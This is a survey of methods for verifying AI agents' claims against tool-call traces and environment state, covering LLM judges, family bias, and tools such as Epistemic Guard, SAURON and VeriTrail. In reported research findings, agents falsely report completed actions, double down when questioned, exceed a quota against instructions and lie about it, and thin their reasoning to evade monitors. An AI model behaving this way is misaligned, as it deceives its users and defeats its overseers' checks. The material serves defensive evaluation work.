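Fine-tuning improved two small Qwen models on HaluCheck, but their performance dropped on outside tests of English text and agent runs. The detectors trained on ToolHACE could have the same problem. Before relying on a trained detector, an operator should test it on answers from the product it will check.

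Judges are much more accurate when they have a specific question. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave judges one requirement at a time and asked whether a research report or a coding agent's run met it. Human annotators had labeled all 2,458 cases. The scores below are the mean of the accuracy on met requirements and the accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%.

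| Material | Average length | Best judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 tokens | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5% |
| Coding runs | 49,400 tokens | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the people. Judging was easier than usual because the researchers had removed ambiguous requirements, and asking about one requirement at a time probably helped too. When they put four or five requirements about a coding run into one request, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten percentage points. A checker should therefore submit one claim per request, with the relevant tool result, though finding that result in a long trace is a separate problem.

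The judges made two common mistakes. Some accepted a requirement when the run met only part of it, and others added conditions it did not contain. A judge making the first mistake might accept "I have emailed the summary to Dana" because the agent wrote a summary and called the email tool. Stricter instructions helped some judges and harmed others. On coding runs, they raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

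### Can a model judge its own family's answers?

Many operators would find it convenient to check an answer with the model that wrote it or another model from the same developer. Most research on the resulting bias asks judges to compare answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked eight answers to each medical question. On average, they ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did.

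*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller preference, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, in four older families of open-weight models. Familiarity may partly explain it, since models predicted text from their own family more easily, and the preference shrank by 61% after the researchers accounted for this. The order of the answers mattered more, and swapping the two answers changed 55% of the verdicts. This problem does not arise when a judge checks one claim against a tool result, because there is no second answer.

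A judge can still show family bias when it gives a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program could check, such as whether code passed a test or a text contained no commas. They compared how often each judge wrongly accepted its own failures with how often it accepted those of unrelated models.

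On the coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to accept a failure if the code was its own. Such mistakes were rare, as it was right in 97% of all cases, but a checker is meant to catch these failures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and several other models showed no clear bias. On the test of written instructions, the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges, and more reasoning did not reduce it. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

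Two other studies found little or no family bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges scored answers against detailed criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average score of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 scored both sets almost equally. The study included only one model from each family, so it cannot rule out family bias in general. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, also found no strong tendency for judges to excuse their own family's failures. The bias seems to depend on the model and the task.

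A judge from the same family as the model it checks can also miss errors even if it doesn't favor that model's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, tend to make the same mistakes. If the model misreads a date in a tool result, the judge may misread it the same way and accept the incorrect claim.

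A judge from another model family is therefore the safer default. Before using a related model, an operator can test it by inserting known errors into answers from both families and comparing how many the judge misses in each.

A second judge from another model family can also be more useful than asking the first one again. Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes by one judge improved accuracy up to about three to five votes. Further votes added little because they cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time. Different judges tend to make different errors. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap in errors was 16% on research reports and 21% on coding runs. An operator who flags a claim whenever either of two judges rejects it will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

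## Checking what the agent says it did

When an agent says it did something, such as "I ran the tests" or "I emailed Dana", the checker must determine whether the agent made the call, whether the call succeeded and what it changed. Comparing the claim with the text of the tool results is not enough.

### How often agents misreport their work

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model's outputs often described actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop it did not have. When users questioned these claims, its replies often added more invented details to support them. A tool-call trace would have shown that the claim about running code was false, because the trace would have contained no call that ran the code.

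Agents with working tools also make false reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that meet an obstacle, such as an unavailable download tool, and then hide the failure or claim to have completed the operation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the new model's abilities and safety, describes two relevant tests. One used coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counted final messages that misrepresented what the model had done, such as false reports of completed actions or checks. In the other, the model needed a search tool that was unavailable, and OpenAI counted the answers that didn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed the first test four times as often as Astra and the second ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behavior.

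These ratios show improvement over a model with a poor record. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results", according to R&D World. The ratios don't show how often Astra still misreports its work, but other tests measure this as a percentage.

| Behavior tested | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | 4.6% (Anthropic's June 2026 release) | 65.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
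| False data labels in a simulated research task | 0.17% (GPT-6 Astra) | 36% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Less severe misconduct in simulated coding work | 13.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 19.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The first row comes from Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The second comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and evaluated Astra for OpenAI. Apollo does not find Astra's low rate very reassuring, because in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort, the model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test.

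The third row is the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had each model continue from the same point, and used a monitor to flag misconduct. The flags cover carelessness and getting around restrictions as well as false claims of success, so the 13.6% figure does not measure false reports alone. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI found less revealing in Astra than in earlier models. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from misconduct that the monitor could no longer detect.

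### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

If a user doubts a report and asks the agent whether it really sent the email, the reply is more text from the same model and can repeat the false claim. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a test in which Apollo gave an agent 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised a sub-agent's quota to 500 and delegated the work. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent claimed it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success. In Apollo's research task, Astra also sometimes repeated its false claims when a human asked follow-up questions.

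An agent's admission can also be wrong, since it could apologize for failing to send an email that it did send. Asking which tool call supports the claim is more useful, because the user can then look up that call in the trace.

The reasoning that many models write before they answer can contain more information. If it includes "the email failed, but I will report it as sent", a reviewer has a strong lead. In tests that OpenAI added to the o3 card in April 2026, monitors that read the reasoning detected problems much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

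The reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the model occasionally considered how a grader would score its work but did not write this down. During some forbidden actions, researchers also found signs of concealment in the model's internal activity that did not appear in its written reasoning.

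Astra's reasoning is harder to use in this way. OpenAI found that it contained less evidence of misconduct than the reasoning of earlier models. In one test, Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, which sometimes let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text.

Much of this research concerns deliberate misconduct, but a false report can also be a mistake. If an agent overlooks an error message, its reasoning will probably not mention the error. A reviewer can treat suspicious reasoning as a reason to investigate, but should not accept a claim just because the reasoning shows nothing suspicious.

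### From a claim to a verdict

A checker can test a claim about an action in five steps.

1. **Detect the claim.** "I emailed Dana" reports a completed action. "I can email Dana", "I will email Dana" and "I tried to email Dana, but it failed" do not.
2. **Find a matching call.** The claim about Dana needs a call to an email tool. A claim about tests may need a closer look, because many agents run tests through a general command-line tool, and only the arguments show which command they ran.
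3. **Check that the call ran and succeeded.** The harness may have rejected the request, or the tool may have returned an error.
4. **Check the target.** The recipient must be Dana, and if the agent claims to have updated three files, there must be successful updates to three files.
5. **Inspect the environment state.** The checker looks at the mailbox, file or database record that the action should have changed.

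The order of events can matter too. If an agent ran its tests, edited the code and then wrote "all tests pass", the trace contains a successful test run, but for an older version of the code.

The last step depends on the kind of action:

| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Evidence in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| "I emailed Dana." | An email call to Dana's address, without an error | The message is in the sent folder |
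| "All tests pass." | A test run after the last edit, with no failures | The tests pass when the checker repeats them on a copy of the code |
| "I deleted the old logs." | A successful delete command that names the logs | The logs are gone from the folder |
| "I added your request to the booking." | A successful update to that booking | The request appears in the booking record |

The checker should read the environment directly, not through the agent, soon after the run. A week later, someone else may have changed a booking the agent made.

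The absence of a matching call in the trace contradicts the agent's claim only if every action has to pass through the recorder. If the agent can act in some other way, the claim is left without evidence from the trace, and the checker has to look for evidence in the environment.

### Epistemic Guard

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents open-source software that automates the first four steps. One part records tool calls and the other checks the agent's answer against them.

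The recorder is a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. It handles calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and writes a signed receipt for each one. Every receipt has one of four outcomes. The last column of the table below applies them to the claim "I emailed Dana".

| What happened | Recorded as | Verdict on the claim |
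|---|---|---|
| The tool finished normally | Ran and succeeded | Supported, if the recipient was Dana |
| The tool reported an error | Ran and failed | Contradicted |
| The server rejected the request, for instance because of an invalid argument | Did not run | Contradicted |
| The server crashed during the call | Ran and failed | Unclear, as the email may have gone out before the crash |

Maxwell tested the recorder on 40 calls, ten for each outcome, and it classified all of them correctly. Epistemic Guard accepts only the first outcome as support for a claim. This is reasonable for deciding whether to trust the answer, but after a crash someone should check the sent folder before the agent retries, or Dana may receive the email twice.

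As with any recorder, an action that bypasses it leaves no receipt, for instance if the agent sends an email from a command line.

The second part of the software checks each answer before the user sees it. It first sets aside text that does not assert a completed action, such as negations, conditions, quotations and code. A small language model then looks for claims of completed actions in the remaining clauses. If it finds one, code searches the receipts of successful calls for a match in the kind of action, the number of actions and the target. The code compares whole names, so a call that changed `myconfig.json` does not support a claim about `config.json`. If nothing matches, the software marks the unsupported passage and writes a prompt for the agent to correct its answer.

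Maxwell tested this checker on 250 fixed cases, and later on 60 live traces recorded as two open-weight models called tools.

| | 250 fixed cases | 60 live traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with false claims that it caught | 118 of 122 (97%) | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| Sound answers that it flagged | 13 of 128 (10%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 76.7% |

The detection rate barely changed, but the false alarm rate nearly quadrupled. With only 34 sound answers, the actual false alarm rate on such traces could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 55%. Even 24% is more than twice the rate on the fixed cases.

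The fixed cases were easier partly because many did not require matching claims to calls. A hundred were chat replies from models without tools, so any claim of an action was false and there were no receipts to search. The checker scored 91% on these with or without the matching step. The live traces included successful calls with the wrong target, tool errors, rejected requests, crashes and answers that relied on two tools.

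The 13 false alarms on live traces had two causes. Six involved tools with names such as `execute_sql` and `git_commit`, which the checker could not match to the agent's wording. An operator could fix these by registering the names. The other seven came from sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed". The checker treated "attempted X" as a claim that X had succeeded, so it flagged accurate reports of failure.

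Maxwell accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed claims, because a false alarm causes only one retry, while a missed claim can corrupt later work. But a retry can also be harmful, because if the software fails to detect a successful call and prompts the agent to correct itself, the agent may repeat the action.

Tests of simpler versions show what each step contributes. A version that searched for fixed word patterns caught none of the 26 false claims in the live traces, because agents describe their actions in too many ways. A version that used the language model without receipts wrongly flagged 24 of the 34 sound answers, compared with 13 for the full system.

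A general language model did about as well as Epistemic Guard on the live traces. Maxwell gave Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model acting as a judge, the user's request, the successful calls and the answer. The judge caught all 26 false claims and wrongly flagged 12 sound answers, but its difference from Epistemic Guard was not statistically significant. It took 72 milliseconds per answer and needed a graphics processor, while Epistemic Guard took 9 milliseconds without one. Few users would notice that difference after a run of several seconds, so cost and hardware are better reasons to choose between them.

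### When the call succeeds but the task does not

Epistemic Guard does not inspect the environment, so a call counts as successful if the tool reports success. The agent may still have changed the wrong record or left part of the task undone. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

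ThinkingBox is a test environment that checks for this. Its benchmark contains 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support.

1. ThinkingBox creates a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket.
2. The agent talks to a simulated guest, played by a language model, who gives the booking reference and the preference only when asked.
3. The agent uses the available tools to look up and change records.
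4. After the conversation, code compares the records with the expected result, in which the booking contains the request and the ticket is marked as solved.
5. A judge checks one point of wording, namely whether the agent told the guest that the room is subject to availability.

The test does not require a particular sequence of calls, because an agent might reasonably read the ticket before the booking or retry a failed lookup.

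Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. The best, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65.36% of its runs. It completed 91.12% of the 507 tasks at least once, but only 128 (25.25%) in all 20 runs. An operator therefore cannot check an agent once on a task and trust its later reports on that task.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, adds results for newer models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs, about the same as GPT-5.4, but completed 241 tasks in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra had a lower success rate of 58.3% and completed 231 tasks in all 20 runs.

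#### What a trace shows about failed runs

Microsoft sorted the failed runs into four categories. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. In 12.1%, a call succeeded but made the wrong change. In 7.9%, the final response was incomplete, contradictory or premature, and in 2.5% the agent never attempted the required change.

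If the agent continues as though a failed call had worked, a checker can find the error in the trace. Wrong changes are harder to catch because the call has no error. Their share may also be higher than 12.1%, because Li and colleagues assign each run to the first category that fits, and tool errors come first. A run with both an unresolved error and a wrong change counts only as a tool error.

Li and colleagues also applied three increasingly strict tests to 79,853 failed runs to measure how many would pass a less thorough check.

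| Test | Failed runs that passed |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a final message and no open question | 84.9% |
| It also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no error | 67.2% |

Two thirds of the failures passed even the strictest of these tests. A checker that matches each claim to its own call would do better because it would detect an error earlier in the run or a call with the wrong target. Some of the final messages may have stated that the task was unfinished, so the figures do not measure false reports. They do show that a normal ending and an error-free last call reveal little about the records.

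Comparing the records with the expected result showed that about 78% of the failed runs left a wrong value in some field, 25% lacked a required change and 43% contained an unwanted change. Many runs had more than one of these faults. Unwanted changes are especially hard to catch by checking only the agent's claims, because an agent that alters a second booking by mistake is unlikely to mention it.

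#### True reports of the wrong action

An agent can also report its actions accurately and still have done the wrong thing. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveler who has booked a suite wants a deluxe room instead, and company policy requires a manager to approve the change first. In 15 of 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveler it was done. A checker that compared this report with the trace and the booking would find every statement supported. To catch the violation, it would also need the policy and a rule that approval must come before the change.

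An agent can also make the right change but describe it wrongly to the user. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, such an agent still passes because the score depends only on the records, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. ThinkingBox scores therefore measure whether agents do the work correctly, while Epistemic Guard tests whether they report it correctly.

ThinkingBox includes the correct final records for every task, which an operator checking real work does not have. The operator can still compare the records before and after a run and list every change. Code can then check that list for each change the agent claimed, and a person or a judge can review any change the user did not request.

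### The failed email in the refund run

In the refund run, the agent wrote "I have emailed the summary to Dana." The only matching call, event e5, had the right recipient but returned an error. Epistemic Guard would record it as a call that ran and failed, so it could not support the claim. The sent folder should contain no message to Dana from that morning, and if a check confirms this, the verdict is "contradicted".

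Checking the sent folder would matter more if the call had timed out. The email service might have sent the message and then failed to confirm it, in which case the agent's claim would be true even though the trace contained an error. The claim would still have been ungrounded when the agent made it, because the agent had received no sign that the email went out.

If the email had gone out normally, both the trace and the mailbox would support the claim. But the summary may have contained the same mistakes as the answer, so the checker should also open file b1, which holds the email's text, and look for the total of $3,410.

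## Finding evidence and the first error in long traces

The refund trace has six events, so a person can read all of it in a minute or two. If file b1, the text of the email, also gives the total as $3,410, the reader can see that the error was already in the email the model wrote at event e4, and that the final answer repeated it.

Many traces are too long to read this way. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. Annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for each trace and marked 841 errors. Automating this work requires finding the few events that matter for a claim, and then the event where an error began.

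### Judging a whole trace in one prompt

The simplest approach is to give a judge the whole trace, but the trace often doesn't fit in the judge's context window. In TRAIL, the average research trace is about 287,000 tokens long and the average coding trace about 617,000. The longest trace has 7.5 million tokens, while many models accept at most one million. Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges did worse as the traces got longer.

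*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. For these models, 6–9% of the research traces and 23–29% of the coding traces were still too long. On the rest, the models were better at identifying the kind of error in a trace than at locating it. Only 29% of the events GPT-5.4 flagged in research traces, and only 7% in coding traces, matched an error the annotators had marked. When the same model judged each event separately, with a few extra checks of the whole run, these shares rose to 82% and 86%. These shares don't account for errors the method missed, and they come from Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software.

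A judge that looks at each event separately can miss the evidence that makes one of them suspicious. In one TRAIL run, a user asked for two airflow figures from a YouTube channel. A search agent couldn't find them, so the main agent offered approximate values, and the final answer was "1325, 1250". The judge gave this last event a low score but described the figures as correct in its explanation. A separate check of the whole run labeled the answer fabricated.

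Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, instead give the judge one step at a time, along with a list of the tool calls and results from earlier steps. The list leaves out the model's prose and any later results, so a guess counts as unsupported even if a tool confirms it afterwards. On runs with inserted errors, five models judged 94% to 96% of the steps correctly with this list, compared with 89% to 95% when they read the whole run at once. But the list grows with the run, so a long trace can still make the prompt too long.

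### How SAURON gathers evidence

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a verifier developed at Scale AI that avoids this problem by leaving the trace outside the prompt and letting a model search it. SAURON is designed to decide whether a run met each item on a list of criteria. To check an answer, an operator could turn each of its claims into a criterion, such as "the total in the answer matches the rows from the refund query".

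In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies "Done—report updated" after a run of 51 events. SAURON checks the run against 30 criteria as follows.

1. **Group the criteria.** A small model puts criteria that probably need the same evidence into groups of at most 12. It also writes a short briefing on where to look, which SAURON does not accept as evidence.
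2. **Search the trace and the environment state.** Each group gets its own investigator, a model that sends queries and receives limited replies. By default, a search returns at most 20 matches, and no reply exceeds 24,000 characters.
3. **Submit claims with their sources.** When the investigator finds something relevant, it writes a claim and gives the exact location of the evidence, such as an event identifier or a spreadsheet cell.
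4. **Check each claim.** The software fetches the source from that location. Code compares exact values, and a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation. This call sees only the claim and the source, so the investigator's earlier reasoning cannot influence it. Rejected claims go back to the investigator with a reason.
5. **Decide.** The investigator proposes a verdict and cites verified claims. SAURON accepts the verdict only if those claims support it, and stores them with it.

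Sanayei and colleagues call the stored evidence a receipt, but unlike the receipts described earlier, it is not a signed record of a tool call.

SAURON does not treat a search with no matches as proof that something never happened, because the investigator may have searched for the wrong words or seen only part of a long result. To verify that the agent never called a certain tool, SAURON uses code to check every recorded call.

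#### A saved total that conflicts with the trace

One of the 30 criteria requires the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data the agent retrieved. The investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the tool result, so the report fails this criterion.

The agent had updated the report, so its reply was accurate, and a checker that only looked for a successful update would find nothing wrong. The total looks plausible and the lookup succeeded, so the checker has to compare the report with the trace to find the error. The checker can look at the arguments of the call that saved the report to find out whether the agent wrote the wrong total or something changed it later.

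Sanayei and colleagues also tested mismatches of this kind by fault injection. They made 637 pairs of runs, with a fault inserted in one run of each pair. Two of the 13 fault types created a conflict between the trace and the environment state. In one, the researchers changed a stored value but not the agent's report of it. In the other, they deleted a value that a tool had reported saving.

On these two types, SAURON's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 90 and 100 percentage points. Gandalf, a rival verifier that inspects the environment with tools, also received the full trace for this test. It flagged the sound versions more often than the faulty ones for both types, so access to both the environment and the trace was not enough to tell them apart.

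The results below cover all 13 types. Autorubric is a judge that reads everything in a single prompt and cannot access the environment. All three verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric with the full trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with the full trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |

SAURON did worst on traces where the researchers had moved a tool call to after the agent's final reply. On those traces, its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 69 percentage points, while Autorubric made no mistakes. The order of events may be easier to see when the whole trace is in the prompt.

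#### Accuracy and cost without inserted faults

The main test used 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant in a simulated environment. Human annotators had judged 2,586 criteria and found about 30% unmet. F1 here measures how well each verifier identified the unmet criteria.

| Verifier and model | Evidence besides the final answer | F1 | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
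| SAURON, GPT-5.6 Sol | State and trace | 96% | $298 |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.6 Sol | State | 92% | $388 |
| Archipelago, GPT-5.6 Sol | Changes in the state | 92% | $2,058 |
| Autorubric, GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 65% | $76 |
| SAURON, GPT-5.6 Luna | State and trace | 91% | $8 |

In the last row, SAURON with the small model Luna was nearly as accurate as Gandalf with Sol, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Sanayei and colleagues then removed parts of SAURON to see what each contributed, using 860 decisions from the two tests.

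| Change | Effect on F1 | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | 15 points lower | None |
| Whole trace in the prompt | 1 point higher | Three times as high |
| No checking of claims against their sources | 3 points lower | 40% lower |
| One investigation for each criterion | 1 point lower | 63% higher |

The trace would probably matter less in ordinary use than the first row suggests, because 354 of the 860 decisions come from the fault injection test, where many faults are visible only in the trace. In the main test, Gandalf reached an F1 of 90% without the trace even on criteria about the agent's actions, perhaps because many actions leave signs in the files or the final answer.

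The second row seems to conflict with the TRAIL results, where judges did badly when given the whole trace in one prompt. But the assistant's runs were fairly short, with a median of 53 events, and the investigator could still query the environment and had its claims checked. On runs like these, the main drawback of including the whole trace is its cost.

#### Disagreements with the human annotators

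SAURON's judgments differed from the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, or 2.5%. The two annotators who judged each criterion had disagreed on 5% before a senior annotator settled the differences.

Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases. In 48 of them, SAURON had applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators. For instance, one criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave only "May 22", which the annotators accepted and SAURON did not. In six cases SAURON was more lenient. It accepted debt payments of $1,470 and $570 where the criterion required a stated total of $2,040.

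Only three disagreements were about the evidence. In two, SAURON ran out of its search budget, and in the third, it accepted a milestone labeled "LLC filed" as proof that someone had filed the papers. Clearer criteria would therefore have prevented more disagreements than better searching would have. The review could not reveal mistakes that SAURON and the annotators both made.

When the budget runs out, SAURON marks the remaining criteria as not met and adds a note that evidence is missing. An operator should keep this note to avoid counting these claims as contradicted. An agent could still mislead SAURON's model calls by writing text in its trace or files to influence the verifier, and the tests did not include agents trained to do this.

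### Locating errors in TRAIL

TRAIL is a harder test for SAURON because the errors are real and there is no environment to inspect. Annotators assigned each error to an event and to one of 21 categories, including invented tool outputs, wrong tool choices and repeated calls. About 42% of the errors are formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, so a TRAIL score reflects the ability to find errors in general more than the ability to find confabulation.

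This table compares SAURON with TRAIL's own judge, which reads each trace in one prompt. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | SAURON, research | One prompt, research | SAURON, coding | One prompt, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing which categories occur in a trace (F1) | 53% | 46% | 68% | 47% |
| Marked events found | 73% | 55% | 43% | 21% |
| Errors found with the right event and category | 44% | 22% | 10% | 4% |

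On coding traces, SAURON found 43% of the marked events but matched only 10% of the errors on both event and category. It often found the right event but assigned the error to a different category. The whole test cost $841 with SAURON and $405 with the single prompt. Limited queries save less here because a verifier may have to read the entire trace to rule out a category of error. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, SAURON cost $202 and still beat the single prompt with Sol on every measure.

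Some of the low scores come from inconsistent labels. Madvil and colleagues describe a trace in which a model called a page-scrolling tool with the same faulty arguments in four steps. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's event in two steps and to the model's event in the other two. Sanayei and colleagues reduced this problem by applying one rule for error locations to every verifier's output. Some categories also overlap. When a model skipped a planned search and answered from memory, the annotators labeled the event as both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance".

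Madvil and colleagues report a much higher score of 64% for identifying the right event and category on coding traces. Their score is the share of flagged errors that were correct, while SAURON's 10% is the share of marked errors that it found. A method that correctly flagged one obvious error per trace would score 100% by the first definition and very little by the second.

### Naming the step where a confabulation began

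TRAIL's task is to find every error in a trace, but the first error usually matters most for repairing an agent. Once a model has written an unsupported figure, the figure becomes part of its input for later steps and may reappear in a calculation, an email and the final answer. A checker that counts these as separate errors makes one mistake look like several. Correcting only the final answer leaves the figure in the email. The first occurrence is more useful because a developer can check what the model had received just before it.

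Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether language models can name this step. They call a step responsible if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would turn a wrong final answer into a right one. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y₀ and y(τₜ) = y₀ }

Here *τ* is the original run, *τₜ* is the run with step *t* corrected, *y* is a run's final answer and *y₀* is the correct answer. If the refund agent first wrote "$3,410" in the email, correcting the email would probably have corrected the total in the answer, so event e4 would be responsible for that error.

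This definition requires the correct answer, which someone checking a live run usually does not have. It also excludes lucky guesses, because no step is responsible when the final answer is right.

*AgentHallu* contains 693 runs from seven agent systems, with an average of 7.6 steps. In 443 of them the final answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best results were these:

| Method | Best model | Responsible step named correctly | Random guessing |
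|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run in one prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first error | GPT-5 | 42.7% | Not reported |

GPT-5 named only 32.7% of the steps correctly when it got the whole run in one prompt, and it did considerably better reading one step at a time. But reading this way used more than three times as many tokens and made GPT-5 slightly worse at deciding whether a run contained an error at all. The judge also stops at the first step it flags, so if it wrongly flags step 2, it never reaches the real error in step 5.

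Errors in tool use, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were the hardest to locate. The five commercial models identified the right step for 12% of these on average, compared with 55% of reasoning errors. Missing calls may be especially difficult because there is no faulty call to point to. Accuracy was also lower on longer runs, averaging 30% across three models for runs of up to five steps and 11% for runs of 11 or more.

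These results probably underestimate what a judge could do today. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four judge models fully agreed, leaving the harder ones. Human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in only 78% of cases.

A simple search may be enough to find where a wrong value first appeared. Once a checker has found that $3,410 is unsupported, code can look for the first model output that contains it, which is event e4 in the refund run. Searching works less well for an error without a distinctive value, such as a misunderstood request.

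### Tracing a claim back with VeriTrail

Microsoft's VeriTrail checks each claim in the final answer by working backwards from it. It is meant for processes in which models write intermediate texts that other model calls use, such as summaries of summaries. It requires a record of which texts were inputs to which others.

1. A model reads the texts that served as direct input for the final answer and selects the sentences that support or contradict the claim.
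2. From these sentences, a model decides whether the claim is fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
3. If the claim is supported or inconclusive, VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts that supplied the sentences. If the claim is not supported, it moves back to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
4. VeriTrail repeats this until it reaches the original sources or has found the claim unsupported a set number of times in a row.

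In an example from Microsoft based on news articles, the final answer claimed that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. One of the texts behind it said only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales. VeriTrail found the claim unsupported there and again one level further back, so it traced the error to the final answer.

An error can also arise earlier. Suppose a sub-agent reads the 20 refund rows and reports that most were for late deliveries, which the rows do not support. The main agent then repeats the claim. VeriTrail attributes the error to the last stage that still supported the claim, which here is the sub-agent's report. Changing the main agent's instructions would not fix the problem, because it repeated its input accurately.

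Microsoft tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and on 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The alternative methods checked each claim directly against the original text. One had a model judge the claim using the 15 most similar passages, and another gave a model the whole book or all the articles.

| Method | Detection rate, books | False alarm rate, books | Detection rate, news | False alarm rate, news |
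|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one unsupported verdict | 86.5% | 17.2% | 89.8% | 23.8% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 70.8% | 3.6% | 55.9% | 3.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 69.8% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 9.5% |
| All the text in one prompt (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 31.2% | 9.7% | 70.1% | 54.9% |

When VeriTrail required three verdicts, it caught about as many errors as the retrieval method and raised far fewer false alarms. Stopping after one verdict caught more errors but also flagged many sound claims, so an operator can choose the setting based on whether missed errors or false alarms are worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a current one would probably do better when given all the text in one prompt.

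The human labels in these tests record only whether each claim was supported, not where an error arose, so the results do not show how often VeriTrail identifies the right stage.

VeriTrail is also less useful for a simple run like the refund agent's. Each model call in that run receives the whole conversation so far, so almost every earlier event counts as an input and working backwards narrows the search very little. The method helps more when sub-agents work from separate material, or when an agent continues from a summary and the trace still contains the messages that were summarized.

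## Claims the trace cannot settle

The refund agent wrote that October's total was "more than in September", but its only query covered October. The comparison therefore gets the verdict "without evidence", though it may well be true.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In answers that used web search, upwards of 15% to 20% of the claims matched none of the pages the search had returned. In ChatGPT's answers, a judge model gave these claims an average factuality score of 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. Unsupported claims are therefore more likely to be wrong, but the gap is too small to treat them all as false.

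### Four ways to handle an unsupported claim

| Choice | In the refund run | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the claim | Delete the comparison | The user may lose a true and useful statement |
| Label it | Add "the agent did not look up September" | Users may ignore the label |
| Make the missing call | Query the September refunds over $100 | It takes time, and the data may have changed |
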